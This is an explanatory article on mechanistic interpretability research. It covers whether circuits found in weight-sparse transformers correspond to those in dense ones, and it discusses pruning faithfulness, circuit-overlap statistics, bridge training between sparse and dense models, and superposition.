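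Drori blames the pruning method, not sparse training. A sparse model could have a simple mechanism that pruning fails to find. But this leaves the comparison with dense models unsettled, because both circuit sizes come from pruning. The 16-fold difference might reflect how easily a search can assemble a working circuit from each model's parts, rather than how simple the models' own mechanisms are. Drori suggests repeating the comparison with a pruning method that passes a faithfulness test.

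### Removing nodes at random or adversarially

One reply to Drori explained how circuits like these can arise and proposed a remedy. If we remove many nodes at once, their effects may cancel, even if each is important.

For example, suppose four nodes contribute +4, −3, +2 and −1 to a model's preference for "her" over "him", for a total of +2. A circuit that keeps only the third node matches the model's preference exactly, because the other three contributions add up to zero, but it omits the two largest contributions. If we remove only the first node from the full model, the preference becomes −2 and the model answers "him".

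The remedy is to keep the nodes in the circuit and remove only some of the others, chosen either at random or by an adversary, which is an optimisation procedure that searches for the most damaging choice. If the circuit contains everything that matters, no choice should do much harm. The adversary has to remove the same nodes for every input in a batch, since otherwise it could exploit random noise in each input and break even a faithful circuit.

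In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) applied this test to a dense four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They first expressed each weight matrix as a sum of parts, each of which reads one direction in activation space and writes to another, and then looked for the parts that a given prediction needs.

| Prediction | Parts needed if all others are removed | Parts needed against an adversary |
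|---|---|---|
| "her" in "The princess lost her crown" | 6 | 150 |
| "his" in "The prince lost his crown" | 6 | 160 |
| The closing bracket in "< u , v >" | 14 | 158 |

The six parts for "her" even gave the right answer when "lady" replaced "princess", so testing a similar prompt did not reveal the problem. When the adversary chose which of the other parts to remove, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Random removal did not help much in this case, because the adversary also broke the 14-part circuit it produced. In a post about the work, also called *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the researchers write that this casts some doubt on the circuits found by most other methods.

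Even 160 parts were not quite enough for "his", because the adversary still lowered its probability from 0.51 to 0.38. Bushnaq and colleagues tested a dense model, so we can't tell how many nodes a weight-sparse model would need in the same test. If its circuits grew as much as these did, the claim that sparse models have small circuits would hold only under a lenient test. If they stayed small, the case for sparse training would be much stronger than it is now.

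The dense model's mechanism in the angle-bracket example can also be compared with the sparse circuit for quotation marks. In both, attention carries information about an opening mark to where the model must close it. Removing two of the dense model's parts cut the probability of the correct bracket from 0.55 to 0.05, and the model predicted other closing marks instead, such as a round bracket. It still had the information that a mark was open, but not which kind of mark.

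The two mechanisms differ in detail. The sparse circuit uses one head with a constant query. The dense model depends on attention in both layer 1 and layer 2, and the search in layer 2 depends partly on layer 1's output. Removing the relevant output of either layer reduced the probability to about 0.02. "Finds the opening mark and copies its type" is therefore roughly true of both models, but a more detailed explanation of the sparse model would be false of the dense one. The models also differ in size, training text and task, so we can't attribute the difference in mechanism to sparsity.

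### Explaining one weight at a time

Drori's objection concerns the choice of which nodes to remove together. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoid that choice by removing a single weight from an otherwise complete model. They then ask whether a short rule can describe where in a text the weight matters.

A language model looks at the places where removing the weight changes the predictions most, and writes up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions. A rule might pick out every "import" or "from", for instance. To test a rule, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim delete the weight everywhere and restore it only where the rule applies. *Recovery* is the share of the damage that this repairs. They also restore the weight only where the rule does not apply, and call the share repaired in that case the *inverse*. The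 score is

min(recovery, 1 − inverse).

Suppose deleting a weight raises the loss from 2.3400 to 2.3410. Restoring it where the rule applies lowers the loss to 2.3401, so recovery is 0.9. Restoring it everywhere else lowers the loss only to 2.3408, so the inverse is 0.2 and the score is 0.8. A weight counts as interpretable if its best rule scores at least 0.75 and applies to at most half of the text.

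They tested Gao and colleagues' sparse model, two models from Drori, one sparse and one dense, and the dense model Pythia-70m. The table gives the percentage of nonzero weights that passed. The last column includes a weight only if its average score over ten more samples of text is reliably high.

| Model | Same text as the rule came from | New text | Ten further samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
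| Drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

An early version of the study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, reported 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The stricter test lowers all the figures but increases the ratio of sparse to dense. The latest abstract reports 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of the columns. The percentages also vary by as much as 30 points depending on which language model writes the rules, but the order of the four models stayed the same with all four language models tested as rule writers.

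Drori's two models are the fairest pair to compare because both were trained on the same stories. But in the dense models, almost no single weight had a large effect on the loss, so there was often little for a rule to explain. About a quarter of the sparse models' most important weights passed the strict test.

These rules describe when a weight matters, not what it computes. Most use only the current token, which can be too simple. For example, one weight in the quotation-mark circuit makes a closing quote less likely while a string is still open. A rule based only on the current token scored −0.98 for this weight, since the token alone doesn't show whether a quotation mark opens or closes a string. A rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

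The study gives good reason to think that a sparse model's weights are better units of explanation than a dense model's, but this does not imply that the models use different algorithms. A dense model could perform the same steps in rotated form, as in the earlier example. An explanation of the sparse model might then still apply to the dense one, but not weight by weight.

Constraining activations instead of weights makes different units readable. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) kept the weights dense but allowed only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer to be active at any token. Given a description of what activates a neuron, a language model could predict the neuron's activity on new examples with 87% accuracy, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 50% for guessing. The circuits were also small, with a median of 12 neurons for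 a single prediction. Korznikov and colleagues found them by setting the other neurons to zero, so Drori's concerns also apply here. The two kinds of sparse model may have different readable mechanisms for the same task, in which case at most one could match the dense model's.

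## How much overlap between circuits can show

An obvious way to check whether a sparse and a dense network use the same mechanism is to extract a circuit from each and count the parts they share. The usual measure is the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items on both lists by the number on at least one. It ranges from 0 for lists with nothing in common to 1 for identical lists. Two top-ten lists that share eight items contain twelve distinct items in total, so their Jaccard index is 8/12, or about 0.67.

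Whether 0.67 is high depends on how many candidates there were. With only twelve, each list leaves out two, so any two top-ten lists share at least eight items and 0.67 is the lowest possible score. With 1,024 candidates, two random lists would usually share nothing. *Stabilizing Sparse Cox Model using Clinical Structures in Electronic Medical Records* (2014) uses a consistency index that corrects for this. If two lists of k items come from the same d candidates and share r items, the index is

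(rd − k²) / (k(d − k)).

It is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. The table applies it to two top-ten lists that share eight items.

| Candidates | Shared items expected by chance | Jaccard index | Consistency index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8.3 | 0.67 | −0.20 |
| 31 | 3.2 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| 1,024 | 0.1 | 0.67 | 0.80 |

The Jaccard index also depends on the lengths of the lists. Two random halves of the same set have an index of about 0.33, and two random tenths have one of about 0.05. If one list is longer, the index can't reach 1 even when that list contains all of the shorter one. For example, Draye and colleagues' dense and sparse copying circuits have 61 and 9 heads, so their index could be at most 9/61, or about 0.15.

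Ties in the head scores can distort the overlap index in either direction. *Regularized Greedy Column Subset Selection* (2018) points out that breaking ties arbitrarily pushes the index towards its chance value. Breaking them by a fixed rule can inflate it. If all heads in two networks have the same score and we always put the lowest-numbered heads first, both top-ten lists consist of heads 1 to 10, and the Jaccard index is 1 even though the scores contain no information.

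### Dense and sparse networks on the same proofs

*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) compares dense and sparse transformers on short logical proofs in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Given the assumptions and the goal, the model predicts the next step of the proof. For example, if it has proofs of p and of q and the goal is "(p and q) or r", it should choose the left side of the "or" and combine the two proofs, because it has no proof of r.

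The transformers had eight layers and 1,024 attention heads. Some were dense, and in others an L0 constraint like Gao and colleagues' kept 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights at zero. Even the 90%-sparse models were much less sparse than Gao and colleagues' sparsest. After reinforcement learning that rewarded right answers, the dense models solved about 94% of the problems and the 75%-sparse models about 97%.

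For their main comparison, Sheng and Fu extracted circuits from one dense and one 75%-sparse network and ranked the heads by how many of the circuit's connections pass through them. On problems that both networks solved, the top-ten lists had a Jaccard index of 0.666. But many heads were tied, and the ranking broke ties by head number. When Sheng and Fu broke them at random instead, the index fell to 0.028, although the circuits and scores were the same.

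The networks might share a large group of useful heads even though the lower score is 0.028, because a top-ten list is too short to represent such a group. Two random lists of ten drawn from all 1,024 heads would score about 0.005, while two drawn from the same 200 heads would score roughly 0.028.

Head numbers are also arbitrary in separately trained networks, so Sheng and Fu tried a second measure that depends less on them. They grouped connections by layer, by the types of component they join, and by whether those components also belong to the circuits for simpler proofs. Reordering the heads within a layer doesn't change these groups. The top-ten groups had a Jaccard index of 0.163.

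Whether the observed overlap is more than chance depends on the baseline. If we draw groups at random with equal probability, the average overlap is 0.126, and only 4% of draws match or exceed the observed value. But some groups have high scores in most circuits, so a fairer baseline draws high-scoring groups more often. The average overlap is then 0.155, and about a third of draws match or exceed the observed value.

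The next table compares this result with others from the same study. The first four rows use the score-weighted baseline, and the last three use a baseline that matches only the length of the lists.

| Networks compared | Jaccard index of connection groups | Chance baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Dense and 25% sparse | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 0.326 | 0.186 |
| Dense and 75% sparse | 0.163 | 0.155 |
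| Dense and 90% sparse | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| Dense and 75% sparse, before reinforcement learning | 0.137 | 0.139 |
| Dense and 75% sparse, four layers, before reinforcement learning | 0.408 | 0.395 |
| One 75%-sparse network, extracted twice | 0.80 | 0.77 |

The four-layer networks overlap three times as much as the eight-layer ones in the row above, but neither pair's overlap is clearly above chance. In the last row, even the score of 0.80 is only slightly above its baseline.

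Overlap is near chance at 75% sparsity but exceeds the baseline at every other level, including 90%, so the 75% result does not fit a clear trend. Each of the first four rows compares a single pair of networks, so the differences between them may be partly luck. The dense and 50%-sparse networks overlap almost as much as dense networks trained from different random seeds, which score 0.363. That score is a useful yardstick because a sparse network is unlikely to resemble a dense one more closely than another dense one does.

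Sheng and Fu also ran a separate analysis that estimates how much each weight contributes to the difference between a model's responses to two problems with different answers. It then adds up these estimates for each head. There were no ties at the top-ten cutoff. The average Jaccard index for heads was 0.00585, compared with 0.00534 by chance. This means the two networks' top-ten lists shared one head on one of the nine tasks and none on the other eight. The networks shared no top-ten weights, but two random lists of ten drawn from some 400 million weights would not overlap either.

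The scores did identify weights that matter. In 16 of 18 cases, deleting the 10,000 highest-ranked weights raised the loss more than deleting random nonzero weights from the same matrices. So the lack of overlap is probably real, but we would also expect it if both networks ran the same algorithm in differently numbered heads. The two networks shared a training seed and so may have started with the same weights, but Frankle and colleagues' copies of ResNet-20 started out identical and still ended up far apart.

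Sheng and Fu traced the computation for one "(p and q) or r" problem through both networks and found a similar path, though the particular components differ. In each network, queries and keys determine where attention goes, a small group of value components carries the information onwards, and MLP neurons (the ordinary neurons between attention layers) raise the scores of the right commands. A shared algorithm would produce this pattern, but so would many different algorithms, because the description is general enough to fit much of what transformers do.

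### Several circuits for one behaviour

Each network may have many circuits for the same task, which is a deeper problem with asking whether the sparse network's circuit matches the dense network's. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to test every possible circuit, and they found 85 that each computed XOR perfectly on its own.

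Méloux and colleagues then looked for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logic gates, and found an average of 536 per circuit. These readings can conflict. For example, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" always give the same answer but go through different steps. When they widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of readings per network rose from 38 to 910,000. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, so spare capacity seems to be part of the reason there are so many readings.

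*All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports several circuits for one behaviour in GPT-2. The model has to complete sentences such as "When Ann and Tom met, Ann gave a book to" with the name that appears only once. The researchers found one circuit by training a switch for each connection between components, then searched again with a penalty on every connection in the first circuit. With all other connections set to zero, each circuit produced the right name every time. The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, which gives a Jaccard index of 0.041. Random sets of the same sizes would share about 46.

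Circuits with a score this low can still share important connections. In a series of twenty searches with the penalty, 11 connections appeared in every circuit. Each circuit had only about 3% of the model's connections, so by chance there would almost certainly be none common to them all. Those 11 alone chose the right name over 90% of the time. Three of them form a chain from the input through the first MLP layer and one attention head to the output, and this chain alone was right 86.7% of the time. The Jaccard index doesn't reflect these differences in importance because it counts every connection equally.

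Chen and colleagues deny that the chain is necessary. Removing any one of its three connections from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. When they excluded all three from the search, they still found accurate circuits for each of the two orders in which the names can appear, but they found no single circuit that covered both orders with an accuracy above 80%.

It is also unclear how many of these circuits the model uses. GPT-2 has about 32,500 connections in this description, and Drori's nonsense task showed that a search can assemble a circuit for something the model doesn't do. Sparse weights don't remove this problem, since Drori's repeated searches of one sparse model also found circuits that behaved differently.

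In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) tested every subset of a fixed group of twelve neurons, which makes search less of a concern. The models had to answer two-step questions, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Yavuz replaced the neurons' activations with those from the first step alone, which could make a model prefer "France" to "Paris". Replacing all twelve had this effect in 28 cases. In 17 of those, there were two subsets with no neurons in common where replacing either one also had the effect. This was more common when the model was less confident of its original answer.

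Circuits with low overlap can carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five dense Pythia models for a task that requires copying a word from earlier in the text, using rare words for some circuits and common words for others. In the largest model, circuits for different word frequencies had an average Jaccard index of 0.37. Repeated extractions for the same frequency scored only 0.39, so the low overlap between frequencies is little evidence that the model handles rare and common words differently.

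Connections that appeared in the circuits for only one frequency improved performance on the other frequencies 81% to 97% as much as on that frequency. To check that their tests could detect a real difference, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The circuits for the two rules differed in both structure and function.

High overlap isn't conclusive either. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compares circuits extracted with different but defensible settings. The circuits overlapped more than random circuits of the same size, but their functional agreement was barely above chance (Cohen's κ = 0.015).

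A comparison of sparse and dense circuits therefore needs to account for how much two circuits from the same network differ. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) similarly treats a circuit as an estimate that depends on the extraction procedure as well as the network. In Sheng and Fu's experiments, the overlap between two circuits extracted from one dense network exceeded its baseline by about 0.17, while the overlap between circuits from the dense and 75%-sparse networks exceeded its baseline by less than 0.01. The baselines and training seeds differed, but extraction noise probably doesn't fully explain the low overlap between the dense and sparse circuits.

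### The same algorithm in changing heads

Circuits can also be compared by what their components do instead of which components they contain. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) studied the same name-completion task as Chen and colleagues, but in dense Pythia models. They used copies of the models saved at many points over 300 billion tokens of training. By the end of training, the models' algorithm for the task had three steps.

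1. Some heads detect that one name has appeared twice.
2. Other heads use this information to steer attention away from the repeated name.
3. A last group of heads copies the remaining name to the output or makes the repeated one less likely.

To test whether copies of the model from earlier in training used the same steps, Tigges and colleagues ablated the heads responsible for one step and measured the effect that passed through the next step. They divided this by the effect of ablating everything that could feed into the next step. The ratios were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the heads that perform the last step, and they stayed stable once the circuit had formed.

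Meanwhile, individual heads changed roles. In Pythia-160m, one head began copying names after about 4 billion training tokens and stopped at about 30 billion, and other heads took its place. After this change, the description of the three steps would still have been right, but an earlier list of heads would have been partly wrong, even though this was the same network and the heads had kept their numbers.

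The algorithm was also similar in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, with small differences. For example, the larger models used a type of head for detecting repeated words that Pythia-160m did not use. This is encouraging for carrying explanations from one network to another. But all these models were dense, had the same basic design and learned from the same data, and Tigges and colleagues followed the algorithm in detail for only one task. They warn that harder tasks may allow more varied algorithms. Sparse training may also change a network more than extra training or extra parameters do.

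### Which correspondences low overlap rules out

Low overlap is good evidence that two networks don't use the same components only if we know which components to compare. We know this for Draye and colleagues' two versions of GPT-2. Only 5–10% of the compared attention edges matched, so an explanation that names particular edges would mostly fail to carry over. For Sheng and Fu's networks, low head overlap rules out only a match by head number. Comparing their connection groups is a better test. At 75% sparsity, this comparison provides no good evidence that the dense and sparse networks rely on the same kinds of connection in the same layers, but the 90%-sparse result makes it hard to attribute this to sparsity in general.

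Low overlap between circuits isn't evidence that two networks' outputs differ, since both of Sheng and Fu's networks solved most of the problems. It also doesn't rule out a low-loss path between the networks, because such paths can connect networks whose neurons are in different orders.

The sparse and dense networks could still share an algorithm. Sheng and Fu's single example is slight evidence that they do, and a stronger test would use Tigges and colleagues' method to check whether the dense network follows the same steps as the sparse one. Activations could also be translated between the networks even if no single head or neuron has a counterpart, because a translator can combine many components of one network to reproduce one component of the other.

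## Training a sparse network to match a dense one

When two networks are trained separately, we can only look for a correspondence that training happened to produce. Gao and colleagues also tried to create one. They took an already trained dense language model and trained a sparse model to match it, using their usual L0 constraint and extra loss terms. These terms are lower when bridges, which are simple maps between the two models' activations, can translate one model's activations into the other's.

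The dense model doesn't change during this training, whereas retraining a dense model until it becomes sparse can replace the mechanisms we want to understand. But the sparse model might match the dense model's activations at every bridge and still compute them differently.

### How bridges work

Gao and colleagues put a bridge before every attention and MLP sublayer, so two four-layer models need eight bridges.

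A bridge consists of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder estimates the sparse model's residual stream from the dense model's. It applies a linear map and then sets all but the largest values to zero, ignoring their signs. Suppose the linear map gives

(0.2, −3, 0.5, 1, −0.1, 0.4, 2, 0.3)

and the encoder keeps a quarter of the values. The result is (0, −3, 0, 0, 0, 0, 2, 0). The decoder is a linear map in the opposite direction.

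Gao and colleagues point out that each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder. An ordinary sparse autoencoder finds features in a layer's activations but doesn't show how the model computes them. A bridge's features are the channels of a working sparse network, whose few nonzero weights show how the features in one layer produce those in the next.

Training minimises four loss terms. One, the pretraining loss, measures how well the sparse model predicts the next token on its own. The other three connect the sparse model to the dense one.

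Write xᵢ for the dense model's residual stream before sublayer i, zᵢ for the sparse model's, and encᵢ and decᵢ for the encoder and decoder at that point. The matching loss is

Σᵢ [NMSE(encᵢ(xᵢ), zᵢ) + NMSE(decᵢ(zᵢ), xᵢ)].

The normalised mean squared error (NMSE) measures the squared error relative to the size of the target. An error of 1 in a value of 10 counts the same as an error of 0.1 in a value of 1. Without this normalisation, the sparse model could lower part of the loss just by shrinking its activations.

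A low matching loss doesn't guarantee that a translation preserves the information the output depends on, because that information may be a tiny part of the activations. Suppose the residual stream varies equally in 1,000 directions, and one of them stores the type of an opening quotation mark. A translation that loses only this direction has an error of 0.1%, but a network that receives it lacks the information needed to produce the right closing mark.

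The last two terms therefore test whether each network can use the other's activations. In one kind of hybrid pass, the dense model processes the text up to sublayer i, the encoder translates its activations, and the sparse model finishes the computation. In the other kind, the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes. If Sᵢ and Dᵢ stand for everything the sparse and dense models do from sublayer i onwards, and y is the dense model's normal output, the two losses are

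Σᵢ KL(y, Sᵢ(encᵢ(xᵢ))) and Σᵢ KL(y, Dᵢ(decᵢ(zᵢ))).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the hybrid's probabilities are from the dense model's. If the dense model gives a double quote 98% and a single quote 2%, while the hybrid gives each 50%, the divergence is

0.98 ln(0.98/0.5) + 0.02 ln(0.02/0.5) ≈ 0.60.

The loss is zero if the hybrid and the dense model give identical probabilities. Because the target is the dense model's output rather than the right answer, the hybrid has to reproduce the dense model's mistakes too.

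Together, these terms encourage each sparse sublayer to do roughly what the dense sublayer at the same depth does. Translating the activations and then running the sparse sublayer should give about the same result as running the dense sublayer and then translating its output.

With eight sublayers, there are 2⁸ = 256 ways to choose which model performs each one. Gao and colleagues say they would ideally train on every combination, but they use only hybrids that switch models once, eight starting with the dense model and eight with the sparse one. None of these puts a single sparse sublayer in the middle of a dense model, which would test more directly whether two particular sublayers do the same thing.

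### Changing the dense model through the sparse one

Gao and colleagues used the bridges to turn a change in a readable channel in the sparse model into a change in the dense model. They first pruned the bridged sparse model to find its circuit for a task. They then chose a channel from this circuit by hand, looking for one that mattered when ablated and seemed to represent a recognisable feature.

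1. They compared the channel's activation on two prompts that differ in the feature, such as the same string opened with a double quote and with a single quote. At each token, they subtracted the activation on the prompt they would give the dense model from the activation on the other prompt.
2. They multiplied this difference by the channel's row of weights in the decoder. This gave a change to the dense model's activations at each token.
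3. They multiplied the change by a steering strength between 0 and 1 and added it to the dense model's activations.

For example, suppose the channel's value is 2 at a double quote and −2 at a single quote, and its decoder row is (0.5, 0, −0.25). To make a double quote look like a single one, the channel has to change by −4. The dense model's activations at the quote then change by (−2, 0, 1) at full strength, or (−1, 0, 0.5) at half strength.

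Because the decoder is linear, this calculation doesn't depend on the other channels. The dense model keeps the rest of its activations, including any information that the bridge translates badly.

The bridges translate the residual stream before RMSNorm, which rescales it to a standard size, but the chosen channels come after RMSNorm. If the dense model's residual stream is typically five times as large as the sparse model's, the decoder learns to multiply by about five. The two streams have the same scale after RMSNorm, so without a correction the change would be about five times too large. Gao and colleagues correct for this with the ratio of the streams' average sizes.

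They demonstrated the method on two tasks with the same four-layer dense model.

| | Closing a string | Ending a line of code |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt for the dense model | A string opened with a double quote | A line ending in "return True" |
| What the sparse channel represents | The type of the opening quote | Whether the line began with "if", "while" or "except" |
| Where they made the change | Input to the last attention sublayer | Input to the last MLP |
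| Intended effect | Close with a single quote | Add a colon, as after "while True" |
| Result | The probability of a single quote rose steeply | The probability of a colon rose less steeply |

Gao and colleagues describe the results as "consistent with at least partially successful editing in both cases". They plot the probabilities as curves but don't state the final values. The vertical scale is logarithmic and starts at about 0.01 for the single quote and 0.0001 for the colon. On this scale, a rise from 0.0001 to 0.01 looks as large as a rise from 0.01 to 1, but at 0.01 the model would still almost never produce a colon.

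Both charts also have an unexplained reference mark labelled "random". It is a useful control if it shows the effect of a random change of the same size. But if it marks the probability each answer would get from random guessing, it doesn't show whether the particular change mattered.

### Other explanations for the effect

A change to the dense model's activations, chosen through one readable channel, had a large effect. This is more interesting than the fact that some change could work. If we replaced the whole residual stream at that point, at every token, with the one from the single-quote prompt, the rest of the model would have to produce the same output as it does for a single quote. Comparing the two effects would show how much of the relevant information the channel captures.

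Another useful test would be a method that doesn't need a sparse model. We could average the difference between the dense model's activations on many single-quote and double-quote prompts, then add it to the model's activations on a new prompt. If this worked equally well, the sparse model would not have been needed to find the direction that stores the quote type. The sparse model might still help us understand how a network computes that direction, but the demonstrations don't test this.

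The method also misses anything that is the same for both prompts. For example, the quote detector in the sparse string-closing circuit is positive for both types of quote, so a change based on the difference between the prompts mostly leaves it unchanged. We therefore learn that the dense model can use information about quote type at this point, but not that it finds the opening quote the same way the sparse model does.

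Gao and colleagues raise a similar problem with activation patching, a method that copies activations from one prompt to another. In the set-or-string task, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, so patching between them would miss the part of the circuit that copies the name. Their steering method has the same problem.

Another weakness of the colon experiment is that the change comes just before the last MLP, so very little computation remains. A direction that only makes a colon more likely could have the same effect as one that represents a line beginning with "while". We could distinguish these explanations by making the change in the middle of a line. The sparse channel is active throughout a line that begins with "while", so a dense model that used the same feature should not add a colon before the condition is complete.

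It is also hard to say how typical these two tasks are of the 20, especially since Gao and colleagues chose both channels by hand. They used a different sparse model for each demonstration, so they didn't show that one sparse model can explain even two of the dense model's behaviours.

### How much the bridge could do by itself

An encoder could produce a useful feature that the dense model doesn't have. Its linear map can combine information from many dense channels. Keeping only the largest values is nonlinear and can, for example, remove a weak signal whenever stronger ones are present. The decoder is simpler, but it can still turn one sparse channel into a mixture of several dense features.

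A small bridged model shows how much capacity a bridge can have. asher577 applied Gao and colleagues' procedure to one of Drori's dense models of children's stories and published the result as *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*. The sparse model has two layers and a residual stream with 1,024 channels. One in 64 of its weights is nonzero, and it was trained on 3 billion tokens. Judging by its label, the dense model has 128 channels.

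The encoder keeps 256 values, a quarter of its total and twice the number of dense channels. It could therefore copy the dense model's 128 activations into 128 sparse channels without loss, and the decoder could copy them back. The features would then be as hard to interpret as they were in the dense model. Only the L0 constraint on the sparse model's weights would discourage this solution, because the sparse model would have to compute with those features using few connections.

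Each linear map in this example has 128 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights, if none are fixed at zero. That is about a quarter of the number of nonzero weights in a two-layer transformer of standard proportions with this width, vocabulary and sparsity, which has about 524,000, including those for its input and output tokens. We can't fully read an explanation that passes through a map unless we also understand what the map does.

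The hybrid losses limit this problem more at some layers than at others. If a hybrid switches from the dense model to the sparse one near the beginning, the sparse model can do almost all the computation itself and needs only the token identities, which the early residual stream still contains. If the switch comes near the end, little computation remains, so the dense model must already have produced most of the information the sparse model needs. An average over all hybrids could hide a large difference between these cases.

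### Tests that could separate the explanations

Several experiments could show whether a successful translation reflects a shared mechanism or comes from the bridge and its training.

| Experiment | Expected with a shared mechanism | Expected if the bridge or joint training does the work |
|---|---|---|
| Train only the bridges between finished sparse and dense models | Hybrids reproduce the dense model's outputs | Hybrids work much worse than after joint training |
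| Replace the dense model with one that has random weights | Hybrids that switch late predict text badly | They still predict text well |
| Connect several sparse models to the same dense model | Channels for the same feature map to similar dense directions | The directions depend on the sparse model |
| Change an early dense activation and read later ones through the encoders | Later features change as they do in the sparse model | Later features don't follow the same steps |
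| Use text unlike the training data | The models make the same unusual errors | Agreement breaks down |

Joint training can show that a sparse counterpart to a dense model can be built, but not that independently trained sparse models already correspond to dense ones. A bridge that worked between two finished models, without changing either, would be much stronger evidence for the original claim. A failure would be less conclusive, because the models could use the same algorithm in forms that a nearly linear bridge can't translate.

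We would also need to know how well bridges work between two dense models with different random starting weights. Otherwise, we might blame sparsity for differences that occur between any two training runs. Gao and colleagues report that the correlation between losses on individual tokens was 0.93 for a sparse and a dense model and 0.94 for two dense ones. The same comparison would be useful for the matching and hybrid losses.

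A model with random weights is a useful control because its residual stream still contains information about the input tokens. A hybrid that switches early might predict text well just by passing this information to the sparse model. If a hybrid that switches late also predicted text well, the encoder would have to do much more of the computation than we want. We would judge these hybrids on real text, since a random model's outputs would be a meaningless target.

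Gao and colleagues' two sparse models are bridged to the same dense model, which allows another test. If both sparse models contain a channel for quote type, their bridges should translate those channels into nearly the same direction at the same layer of the dense model. Similar directions would suggest that the feature belongs to the dense model and isn't an accident of one sparse model's training, but they wouldn't show how the dense model computes it.

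To test whether the two models compute the answer in the same way, we need to compare them at several layers. We could change the quote type just after the dense model first represents it, run the rest of the model, and use the encoders at later layers to see which sparse features change. We would then make the corresponding change in the sparse model. If the same later features changed at the same tokens, this would support the claim that both models follow the same steps. If the final answers agreed but the intermediate changes didn't, the explanation of the sparse model would be wrong about how the dense model produces its answer.

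Inputs outside the training data are useful because two methods that give the same results on ordinary text can give different results on them. With a bridged pair, we could repeat the tests with long nested lists and stray brackets, and use the sparse model to predict the length at which the dense model fails. Accurate predictions would be better evidence than another example of steering raising the probability of a chosen token.

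### Follow-up work and possible uses

There is little published evidence on any of these tests. Gao and colleagues still call their results on existing dense models preliminary in the version for ICML 2026, a machine learning conference. Code for training bridges is public, and asher577 released the weights of the sparse model and its bridges but gives no results for how well they work.

Other follow-up research has mostly examined sparse models without bridges. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, for example, tests the weights of sparse and dense models separately. The same test could show whether a sparse model becomes harder to interpret when it also has to match a dense one. It might, because a dense model may use a method that needs many weights, while the L0 constraint favours a simpler one. Gao and colleagues compared circuit sizes only in models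 trained without bridges. For the bridged model, they say only that its string-closing circuit looks similar to the earlier one.

Yan and colleagues warn that a separate sparse representation can introduce a "fidelity gap" between what researchers analyse and the original model. They also compare their sparse factored weights with exact dense factors, to test whether their smaller circuits come from the sparse connections or just from the factoring. A similar control for bridges would replace the sparse model with a wide dense one trained with the same losses. If the dense model's circuits were equally small and readable, the L0 constraint would not be responsible for the improvement.

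Bridges can't currently make a whole frontier model readable because the sparse model needs so much computation. Gao and colleagues suggest training a bridged model only on a narrow range of important behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests. This would take less computation, but training on fewer kinds of examples would also be less likely to reveal differences between the two models. A sparse model that had learned a shortcut for the selected examples could match the dense model on all of them and differ from it on others. The examples would need to include cases where plausible shortcuts give different answers, and researchers would have to keep some of these cases out of training for testing.

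In announcing the work, Gao and colleagues say their main aim is to train a moderately capable model, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, that people can fully interpret. They present two ways around the inefficiency of sparse training: extracting sparse circuits from existing dense models, and making training for interpretability more efficient. The second would reduce the need for a bridge to a dense model.

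## Dense networks as compressed versions of larger sparse ones

The original claim is that a dense network corresponds to a sparse one of similar structure. But the sparse model that asher577 bridged to a dense one seems to be eight times as wide as its partner. According to the superposition hypothesis, a dense network approximates a much larger sparse network by making many features share fewer neurons. If this is right, the sparse counterpart of a dense network is larger and has a different structure. An L1 penalty on a network of the same size as the dense one could not produce it, because the penalty can remove connections but cannot add neurons.

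### Three features in two dimensions

Suppose a network has to pass three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, through one layer and recover them on the other side. With three units this is easy, since each feature gets its own unit and its own connection. With only two units, we can still give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the others:

v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer's activation is h = x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + x₃v₃. To read a feature back, we take the dot product of h with that feature's direction. Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −0.5, so the reading for the first feature is

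v₁·h = x₁ − 0.5x₂ − 0.5x₃.

The last two terms are interference from the other features. A ReLU after the reading removes the interference when only one feature is present, but not when several are.

| Features present | Readings | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First only | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If three features are each independently present in 1% of inputs, only about 1% of the inputs that contain any of them contain more than one. If each is present in half of the inputs, 57% do. Superposition is therefore a good tradeoff when features are rare.

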